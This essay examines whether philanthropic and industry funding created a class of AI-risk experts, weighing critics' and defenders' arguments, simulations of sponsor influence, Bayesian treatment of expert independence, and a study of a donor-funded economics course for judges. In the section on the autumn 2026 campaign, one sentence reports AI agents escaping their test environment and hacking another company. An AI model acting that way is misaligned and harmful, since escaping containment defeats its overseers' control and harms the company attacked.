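# Did philanthropic and industry money manufacture a class of AI risk experts?

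## What critics charge, what defenders answer, and how the two could be tested

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Part of the field deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For years this was a fringe subject, but in September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, discussed the risks of AI before the UN Security Council, as Yáñez-Richards reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

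A handful of rich donors paid for much of the growth in between. Many of them, like many of the early researchers, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Its first cause was global poverty. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can in 2009 and asked people to give at least 10 percent of their income to fight poverty, according to *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer in The Standard. Some members later took up longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and many of them then turned to AI.

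Critics say the donors manufactured a class of experts, while defenders say the donors found people who deserved support. They disagree about who counts as an expert and why. Resolving that disagreement would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because whether someone was paid doesn't determine whether their claims are true.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who once led it, now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once roomed with her brother Dario, the chief executive.

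Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and campaigns in its own name. Its best-known campaign is the 2023 open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

The FTX Future Fund operated for less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried funded it with money from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and it ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

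AI companies also provide money, mainly by employing safety researchers and more recently by making political donations. The companies are hard to separate from the philanthropists because Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were all early investors in Anthropic.

### From ideology to money

The charge began on the left and at first concerned ideas more than money. In 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, published an essay in WIRED, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, arguing that effective altruism had distorted the AI research agenda and helped create a race to build harmful systems. She and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, then extended the criticism to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. In a joint discussion, Truthdig's *What's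 Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the same few people were associated with several of these movements at once. One example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Other writers emphasized distraction. In July 2023, Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* described a "purely hypothetical risk" that had drawn in donors such as Elon Musk. The technology writer Molly White argued more sharply that year, in *Effective obfuscation*, that people who have just heard that AI may turn everyone into paperclips, or cure every disease, are easy to distract from underpaid data work, biased algorithms and the rights of artists. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) added that extinction looks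 like a neutral topic because nobody favours it, so discussing it spares decision-makers harder trade-offs. Politico also reported in 2023 on donor-funded fellows working in Congress, and after that the debate included who was paying people's salaries.

Torres made a different charge in 2024, arguing in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that the people who warn of doom had started the AI race themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s, co-founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, asked Thiel for money afterwards and got $1.85 million to start DeepMind. Tallinn invested in DeepMind the next year and a decade later led Anthropic's first large funding round. The record of who met and paid whom is fairly firm, and Sam Altman of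 OpenAI has credited Yudkowsky with a part in these events. Torres went much further in claiming that there would be no race at all without these people, but offered that as an opinion.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made money and recruitment central to the criticism. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* she argued that EA had used poverty relief from the beginning to attract people to AI risk. She cited many of the movement's own forum posts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the other causes for drawing people into "the actual plot". MacAskill observed in 2012 that newcomers tended to arrive worried about poverty or animals and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism published a diagram of its outreach as a funnel and wrote that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than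 moving everyone one step along. Weiss-Blatt also drew on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguished a "public-facing EA" from a "core EA" in which the movement's own members receive the grants.

These posts show that some leading members thought AI risk the more important cause and advised discretion about it. They don't show a plan agreed "from day one", as Weiss-Blatt put it, because different people wrote them over several years, and some were complaining about the practice. The movement's spending also counts against the idea that global health served mainly as a public face for work on AI risk. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

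In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which became the best-known name for the charge. He meant EA billionaires and the groups they fund. Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations and her total of more than $1 billion. As proof that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. A gap between two such different countries has many possible causes, and Sacks did not isolate any of them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about EA, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the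 topics the donors fund people to discuss.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, traced the political fight to July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that the company's researchers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and other heads of AI companies agreed.

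Trump called the danger a hoax. He also wrote that the public would soon learn that those who warn of it were "working for people" without America's interests at heart, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). This was the charge of manufacture without a named funder, and his officials supplied a name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described a campaign that, by September 17, cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

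A memo followed, and press accounts differ on who wrote it. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report of November 9 that appeared in Khaleej Times, attributed it to the White House. Axios had obtained the document in September and gave a more exact account. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026), Curi and Caputo wrote that the memo was circulating inside the White House but that its author was an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work there. The memo is therefore an ally's briefing paper, and nobody has shown it to be an official position.

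The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and had put "shrimp over families", and named Dario Amodei among the builders of the network. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" covered his sister and her husband. Amodei and his sister have both denied belonging to the movement. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They also noted that the campaign did not seem to be working, since a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

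The most detailed charges came from a student newspaper, The Stanford Review. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* began with an open letter, signed in July by 1,300 employees of AI laboratories, that called on the government to slow automated AI development. It then traced the two non-profits that had helped organise the letter back to EA donors. Criticism from the left continued too. In October a writer in The New Republic, who despised the White House as much as EA, argued that EA had risen because Silicon Valley billionaires backed it, and that they did so because the philosophy excuses great wealth.

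### Two versions that contradict each other

Critics on the left and right agree that a small circle of donors decided which voices the public hears. Those on the left say talk of extinction helps AI companies because it crowds out rules on the harms their products do now. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) presents EA as "the perfect Silicon Valley ideology". Those on the right say the same talk hurts the companies because it invites licensing, liability and moratoriums while China keeps developing AI. The same money cannot have both helped and hurt the same companies overall.

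These accounts might be reconciled by distinguishing between AI companies. Weiss-Blatt accuses EA lobbyists of seeking a strict licensing regime and a clampdown on open-source models, and such rules could burden a small open-source developer while affecting Anthropic fairly little. The Stanford Review offers some support for this combined account. It reports that two congressmen introduced AI bills on July 23, 2026, and that Anthropic ranked second among one's campaign contributors and first among the other's. But companies give to legislators who already agree with them as well as to those they hope to win over, so the rankings don't show whether the contributions or the agreement came first.

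The companies' conduct in 2026 fits neither the left's nor the right's version of the charge well. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all asked for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft tried to make the public more optimistic about AI. This counts only mildly against the left's version, because an executive who calls for restraint gives up little until a government acts on it. It counts more against the right's version, because some of the people it describes as victims are among the loudest in giving the warnings.

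The contradiction also weakens an argument that both sides use, which infers who is behind something from who profits by it. The same speeches can be read as helping the industry or as attacking it, so we can't tell who is behind them from who profits, and have to find out what the money changed.

### The defence at its strongest

Open Philanthropy gave Sacks a bland answer, saying that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, and that politicians of all kinds think so. A better defence consists of three claims.

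The defenders' first answer is that funding tracks merit. If a donor enters a tiny field early and carefully picks the best applicants, most of the field's prominent people will have had a grant from that donor ten years later. Even a long list of funded experts therefore can't show whether the donor picked good people or invented them. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an EA conference that without the AI safety "pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He meant this as praise, but a critic could cite it in support of the charge.

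The second is that concern came before the money. Singer points out that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might do away with their makers. Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", five years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. Musk has been warning about AI for over a decade, according to *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Torres, a critic of the movement, reports that Yudkowsky's blog posts persuaded Tallinn, who then became a donor. But rich men were also part of the early history. Thiel was at the Singularity Summit from its first year.

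The defenders' third answer is that their rivals have funders or financial interests too. Those rivals include AI ethics researchers, who stress present harms such as bias, and the pro-development camp, which opposes most regulation. Sacks has his own venture capital firm. The Democratic donor who told Axios that EA's claims about AI safety were "bullshit" had invested in an AI company. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks funding alone disqualifies an expert, but it doesn't address the suspicion that every camp's experts are partly bought. And if one camp had ten times as much money as another, the poorer camp would still be at a disadvantage even though both were funded.

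### What it would take to manufacture an expert

Much of the dispute conflates two senses of "expert". A person has reputational expertise when others regard that person as an expert, while objective expertise depends on what the person knows. Alvin Goldman argued in *Expertise* (2016) that neither guarantees the other. A specialist who has just moved to a new country may be unknown there, and an impostor may have a good reputation. He preferred to define an expert on a subject as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people do, and who also has a large number of true beliefs in absolute terms. The second condition excludes an astronomer who alone knows of a distant planet but knows only three things about it.

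Donors can fund both kinds of expertise. They can build someone's reputation fairly directly by paying for a title, a seat at a think tank or a media trainer. Objective expertise takes years of study, and a donor who pays for those years helps produce someone who really does know more. Medical schools also produce experts through years of training, so the damaging accusation is that money raised reputations beyond what the experts' knowledge justified.

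This is especially hard to check for AI risk. Goldman conceded that on his definition it may take decades to learn who the experts were, and he regarded forecasting as an unusually difficult test of expertise. Any claim about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a forecast, whereas other laboratories can repeat measurements of how today's systems behave under test. Someone may be an excellent expert on current systems and no better than an informed amateur at predicting catastrophe, yet a journalist will call them an expert in either case. The field is also young, so a person can know more about it than almost anyone else and still know very little.

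"Manufacture" can also mean any of three things. *Creation* is the claim that money produced experts who would otherwise not have worked on AI risk or held these views. Weiss-Blatt's funnel is one such claim, although MacAskill attributed the conversions to arguments, and grants and arguments can influence the same student at the same time. *Selection* means that donors fund people who already hold a view, their numbers grow and they publish more, and the balance of the field shifts without anyone changing their mind. *Amplification* means that money makes people who would have been experts anyway more visible or better placed.

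The Stanford Review's investigation shows how easily selection, amplification and creation can be confused. One of its subjects is Page Hedley, who leads a non-profit that helped with the July letter. From 2024 to 2025 he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The reporters present this as a money trail, but they also report that Hedley had been active on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. His case looks more like selection or amplification than creation, though even that is a guess, because being involved in EA is not the same as being concerned about AI. The money trail also doesn't explain the letter's 1,300 signatories, whose salaries came from the laboratories they wanted to slow down.

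Each process calls for a different account of what would have happened without the money. An expert the money created would be doing something else, while one it amplified would hold the same views but be less well known. Selection reduces independence, the degree to which one expert's agreement adds evidence to another's. Ten researchers may each be honest and able, but if one donor chose all ten because they were worried, their unanimous worry is much weaker evidence than ten separate opinions.

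The table lists the findings to expect if each process, or merit alone, explained most of the pattern. More than one can operate at once.

| If the main process was | Grants | Careers | Surveys | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Go to people with no earlier record on AI risk | People change subject or opinion after the money arrives | Participants grow more worried during funded programmes than similar applicants who were turned away | Weak by outside standards, if money stood in for ability |
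| Selection | Go to people already worried; equally able doubters get less | Concern predates the grant; funded people stay longer and publish more | Participants differ from their peers on entry and change little afterwards | Individual papers may be sound, while questions that doubters would ask go unstudied |
| Amplification | Go to fellowships, think tanks and media work more than to research | Existing experts gain posts and press coverage soon after funding | Prominent experts are more worried than the wider field | Prominence runs ahead of research record |
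| Merit alone | Follow earlier achievement, including that of people who disagree with the donor | Eminence predates the grant, and unfunded people of equal ability do as well | Funded and unfunded experts hold similar views | Funded work does well on tests that the donor does not set |

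## Models of how funding changes which experts are heard

Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to study how a sponsor can change what a research community believes. They had drug and tobacco companies in mind, not AI donors. The simulations are still useful here because every researcher in them is honest, which isolates the effects of selection and amplification from those of bribery.

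### How a sponsor can shift an honest field

Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) begins with a medical disaster. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, some doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed this idea but was cautious about it, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to measure rather than years.

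Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the quick measure published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. In time, even people without company money used it. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

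In 1986, with industry funding, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as he had in 1978. Holman and Bruner concluded that the companies had no need to corrupt anyone, because they could pick people who already held convenient views, a process they called industrial selection. A single case can't rule out that the money also influenced people's judgement unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money has no such influence.

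In the simulation 20 researchers compare two treatments. Treatment A works 50 percent of the time and treatment B 45 percent, but the researchers don't know this. They also measure success in different ways, so B may look better than A to someone with an unlucky choice of method. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each researcher tries the treatment they think better, between 50 and 100 times depending on how productive they are.
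2. They share the results with colleagues, and everyone revises their opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. The sponsor, who sells B, pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes B look good enough. In one set of runs the method had to show B working more than 48 percent of the time.
4. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives with random opinions. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and is likelier to copy one who runs many trials.

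Even small subsidies made the community significantly less likely to settle on A, and larger ones lowered the likelihood further. The subsidised trials influence colleagues immediately, and the subsidised methods then spread to the next generation. Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials, and a newcomer's chance of learning from any one of them is proportional to the number of trials that researcher runs. If the sponsor pays five of them to run 100 more trials each, the chance that the newcomer learns from one of those five rises from 25 to about 44 percent.

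A sponsor can select among researchers only if their methods differ. Jasper Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug regulation limits how far companies can do this, because rules about acceptable evidence narrow the range of methods. Nobody prescribes how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a donor who wanted to select researchers would have many methods to choose from.

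Holman and Bruner also added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because the sponsor's subsidy had helped its favourites to qualify. The agency helped only when it ignored industry-funded trials. Similarly, a university post or second grant that a researcher received after an AI safety donor's first grant may partly reflect that first grant, so it doesn't by itself show that the donor merely followed merit.

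The simulated sponsor knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real funder does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, replaced it with a sponsor that learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce welcome results. This sponsor still disrupted the consensus, and where methods varied widely it could move the field to the wrong conclusion. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted this effect. But their sponsor is unusually powerful, because it can afford to fund every scientist and scientists without a grant produce no results. They acknowledge that the simulation is far less complex than real science.

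The sponsor in both simulations wants the field to reach the wrong answer. If it favoured methods that made the better treatment look good, the same process would move the field towards the truth. So industrial selection can't show that AI safety donors misled anyone. It shows that a consensus may grow because of a funder's preferences instead of new evidence, and that an outsider can't tell which caused it by asking whether the researchers are sincere.

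The selection model also weakens one of the defenders' answers, that many experts worried about AI before anyone paid them. This is a good reply to the charge that money created their views. But if funders chose experts for views they already held, as the companies chose Morganroth, we would also expect the experts' concern to predate the funding.

### Choosing which real results people see

A sponsor can influence the audience without interfering in the research. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research that suited the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner simulated this tactic, which they call selective sharing, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

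In one model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers, who run no experiments and start out sceptical of the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist. The propagandist shares genuine results, but only those that happen to favour the old treatment. In many runs, the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that the old one was.

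The propagandist relies on small studies that mislead by chance. Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, a study of ten patients has about a 26 percent chance of making it look worse than the old one, so 20 scientists will produce about five misleading studies in each round. With 100 patients per study the chance falls to about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1 percent. Policymakers are hardest to fool when studies are large, the difference between the treatments is large, and they listen to many scientists. Adding scientists to the field often makes policymakers easier to fool if they go on listening to the same number, because the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from.

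Paying for new research was often less effective than sharing other people's research. A propagandist who pays for research does best with many tiny studies. With money for 1,000 trials, that means running 1,000 studies of one trial each and publishing the 450 or so that fail. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a well-meaning journalist who always reports one result from each side. Policymakers still moved towards the truth in these runs, though often much more slowly.

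Some of the propagandist's power came from repetition, because policymakers counted a study twice if they heard about it twice. The propagandist became weaker when Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting. A congressional aide who hears one report's findings from three think tanks could easily make the same mistake, and would be more likely to if one donor paid all three to publicise the report.

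Selective sharing and industrial selection reinforce each other, since a sponsor who has increased the number of friendly results has more of them to share. Sound research can also serve a sponsor's interests. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and his findings helped the industry by drawing attention to causes other than smoking. Critics on the left similarly complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. Hueper's case shows that they could be right even if every paper on extinction were excellent, depending on what audiences actually neglect.

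Whether an audience is misled depends little on motive. A donor who sincerely fears AI could mislead people by introducing reporters only to worried researchers, as could an AI company's press office that introduced them only to calm ones. Weatherall and colleagues concede that modelling alone can't establish that selective sharing delayed action on smoking. For that, they rely on historians who had internal industry documents disclosed in lawsuits. The case against AI safety donors would need comparable evidence about what reporters and officials heard and from whom.

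### An invented field of 100 researchers

Selective funding could raise one side's share of published papers without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, 20 think the risk from AI is high, so they write 20 percent of the papers. A donor then funds 15 of those 20 and triples their output. Those 15 now write 45 papers a year, the other five worried researchers still write five, and the remaining 80 people still write 80. The worried researchers' share rises to 50 papers out of 130, or 38 percent.

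The effect on a casual reader is larger. Before the grants, someone who picked three papers at random would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding that at least two expressed worry. After the grants, the chance is 33 percent.

A survey of the researchers would at first still find 20 percent worried. But suppose newcomers replace ten researchers chosen at random, and each newcomer adopts a mentor's views, with productive researchers attracting more newcomers. About 38 percent of the newcomers would then be worried, and the expected number of worried researchers would rise from 20 to about 22. It would keep rising slowly for as long as the funding continued.

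A rival donor who tripled the output of 15 of the 80 unworried researchers would undo part of this, bringing the worried side's share back down to 31 percent. Selective sharing would have a bigger effect than either donor's research grants. Even if nobody wrote an extra paper, a media programme that introduced reporters only to the 20 worried researchers would leave those reporters hearing one side.

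### What ten warnings are worth

Counting experts instead of papers can counter the effects of funding only if each expert's opinion adds information to the others'. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio measures how much an opinion adds. It is the probability of the opinion if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an expert is 1.5 times as likely to warn of catastrophe when the danger is real as when it isn't. One warning then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Ten independent warnings multiply them by about 58 (1.5¹⁰), and five by about 7.6. The table gives the result for a listener who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent.

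| What the listener hears | Odds multiplied by | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent warnings | 58 | 75% |
| Five independent warnings | 7.6 | 29% |
| One warning and nine people who copied it | 1.5 | 7% |
| Ten people chosen because they warn | 1 | 5% |

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved the result for copying. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To find what a second believer, Y, adds to a first, X, we multiply X's likelihood ratio by this fraction:

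P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, the fraction is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y might have caught X's mistakes, perhaps by running a separate experiment or testing X's reasons against objections X never considered.

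The last row of the table is lower because a donor's selection works differently. The guru in Goldman's example might not have warned, so his warning is some evidence of danger. A donor who looks for ten people who warn will find them whether or not the danger is real, provided the field contains at least ten, so we learn nothing about the danger from hearing them. This is true even if all ten reached their opinions alone, because the donor chose them for those opinions.

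A listener therefore needs to know how many people the donor passed over. In the example of 100 researchers, each might have a 30 percent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, so a warning is again 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real. Each researcher who stays calm is then mild evidence of safety. If all 100 judged independently, 20 warnings and 80 reassurances together would multiply the odds of danger by about 0.08, so a listener who knew everyone's opinion should become less worried. A listener who heard only ten of the 20 warnings and took them for a random sample of the field would multiply the odds by 58.

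David Coady (2006) argued in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gave a qualified defence of siding with the greater number of experts. He still found some truth in the principle, which he explained using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, each person reasonably copies those who went before, so the agreement of many people rests on a few early judgements.

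Jennifer Lackey's objection, which Barnett sets out and partly answers in *Belief Dependence*, is that a follower's opinion can still count as evidence. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he first checked her working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Similarly, a student who reads the arguments about AI risk critically and accepts them adds some evidence, even if a funded course supplied the reading list. Alves and Posselt give a similar example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, in which two specialists each accept a claim after reading the same new book. Each has used their own expertise to judge the claim, so their two endorsements are stronger evidence than one would be.

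Barnett accepts much of this but thinks we still need a rule about dependence. His rule is that if we could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion should count no more than the opinion of one of them. He imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut and one woman who uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions say "male" and she says "female", an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions are all repeating the result of one method. Similarly, if a training programme taught 500 people the same argument and they all applied it in the same way, their agreement should count little more than the opinion of one person who applied it well.

 

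Researchers who share a donor usually have their own training and data, and they argue with one another, so it would be wrong to treat them as copies of a single expert. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two meanings of "independence": deciding for oneself and having a different perspective from the others. A donor's selection can narrow the range of perspectives even while everyone decides for themselves. So testimonials to the integrity of funded researchers, even if true, don't settle how much weight their agreement deserves as evidence.

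It is also unsafe to assume by default that experts are independent. John Pollock suggested that default to Goldman, who disagreed because people in one field are very often influenced by some common third party. A large funder could well be one. The right multiplier for ten funded experts is probably between 1 and 58, and narrowing that range requires facts about how the funder chose them.

### When a funding history counts against a warning

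The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. An example is "A billionaire paid for this research, so AI isn't dangerous." The same reasoning would imply that asbestos is harmless because tobacco money supported Hueper, who warned about it.

A debunking argument is the weaker claim that we would have heard the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the warnings give us no reason to believe in it. Even if it succeeds completely, it only returns listeners to what they believed before they heard the warnings. In the table, the listener who learns that a donor handpicked all ten experts returns to 5 percent, not to zero. Trump infers that the danger is a hoax from who pays the people warning about it, but that conclusion needs separate evidence that AI is safe.

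Knowing who funded an expert also weakens their testimony much more than their arguments or experiments. If a funded researcher publishes a repeatable test, other laboratories can check the result without considering who paid for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Argument Screens Off Authority* recommends relying more on argument and less on authority wherever one can evaluate the argument. The commenter makes an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that a layperson will do worse by trying to check them all than by trying to pick a good authority. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are similarly hard to check because they combine technical results with guesses about companies, governments and future systems. Funding can matter even to a reader who follows every step of an argument, because the best objection may be one that nobody had the money to develop.

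How much weight testimony loses depends on what the donor selected for. Suppose a donor ignores opinions and funds the ten ablest researchers in the field, and all ten are worried. Their warnings keep their full weight, and the odds still rise by a factor of 58 if the ten judged independently. The funding history then gives a layperson a reason to trust these researchers, because the donor chose them for competence.

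Now suppose the donor read the evidence, became worried and then funded ten people because they were worried too. Defenders of AI safety funding might say that the evidence led to the grants, and they would be partly right. If the donor was 1.5 times as likely to become worried in a world where the danger is real, the grants are evidence of danger. But they raise the odds of danger by a factor of 1.5, not the 58 that ten independent experts would justify, because the ten add nothing to the donor's own judgement. The grants would be stronger evidence if the donor had first consulted many independent specialists.

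It can be hard for outsiders to tell a donor who selects for ability from one who selects for opinion. A donor who finds the danger obvious may sincerely see worry as a sign of good judgement and doubt as a sign of carelessness, and so select for opinion while trying to select for ability. The best evidence of which kind a donor is would be how they treat able people who disagree with them.

The same scrutiny applies to experts who say that AI is safe. Goldman thought a layperson should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one, other things being equal, but this does not help if both have a stake in the answer. He also noted that a conflict of interest is often among the easier things for a layperson to discover. Disputes about AI risk may turn to money so quickly partly because far more people can look up a grant than can judge a technical paper. A bias that runs through a whole field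 is harder to detect. Goldman gave the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because they compete for funds.

### What someone would have to measure

Applying these models to AI risk requires measuring quantities that the simulations assume. One is how much experts disagreed before the large donors arrived, since a funder can't favor one view among experts who already agree. Another is how much an applicant's views affect the chance of getting a grant. This can't be measured from a list of grants, which omits people who were rejected and people who didn't think it worth applying. The ideal study would compare how often worried and unworried applicants of equal ability were funded.

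The money's effect on output matters as much. The hypothetical donor tripled output, but a real grant might have little effect on a professor with a secure salary, while a graduate without a job might be unable to do the work without it. The effect on the field also depends on how much funding comes from elsewhere, including companies and rival donors, and on who trains the newcomers. Amplification depends mainly on how many experts a reporter or official consults and how many of those share a funder.

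The simulations fit AI risk badly, partly because their communities stay the same size, so every newcomer replaces someone. AI safety grew, and donors may have added worried researchers without displacing any doubters. In that case, the field without their money might have been smaller rather than more balanced, with hardly anybody having studied the question.

The simulated researchers also get regular feedback on whether a treatment works. In cardiology, a trial eventually counted deaths, and many of the researchers who ran it had taken industry money. No trial can test a forecast of human extinction, so a mistaken one could go uncorrected for a long time, whether it overstates or understates the risk.

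The likelihood ratio is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can compare how often experts warn in worlds where AI is dangerous with how often they warn in worlds where it isn't. The figure of 1.5 is invented. If the true ratio were 1.1, ten fully independent warnings would multiply the odds that AI is dangerous by only 2.6, so the warnings would lose much less evidential value if a donor had selected the experts.

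## Measured effects of donors and sponsors in law, medicine and arms control

Simulations can show how money might affect a body of experts, but researchers in law and medicine have measured its actual effects by comparing people or studies with different exposure to it. Nuclear arms control provides weaker evidence of a different kind, which comes from the departure of one of the field's main donors.

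### An economics course for judges

The law and economics school applies economic reasoning to legal rules and usually judges them by their efficiency. In 1976 Henry Manne, one of its early promoters, started an economics course for US federal judges. Conservative foundations and large companies paid for it. The judges spent two or three weeks at a beachside hotel and could bring their families, but they worked hard. Their lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

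In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) estimated how the course affected rulings. Judges who attended differed from those who didn't even before the course, so the study used only judges who attended at some point. It compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

This comparison is fairly credible for two reasons. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges who had just taken the course did not get an unusual mix of cases. Manne's centre also invited every federal judge and admitted them in order of application, so no donor picked the participants. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session, which made the date of attendance partly a matter of luck.

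The data covered about 200,000 appeal court cases and a million criminal sentences. Ash and colleagues measured the judges' language with software that scored how close each opinion's vocabulary was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". In the table, "short term" means within about six years of the course, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

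| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language, short term | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Economics language, all years | +0.03 standard deviations | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, short term | +16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, all years | +17 points | 8 to 27 |
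| Conservative votes in economics cases, short term | +30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases, all years | +5 points | −9 to 19 |
| Prison sentences for convicted defendants, short term | +6 points | 1 to 12 |

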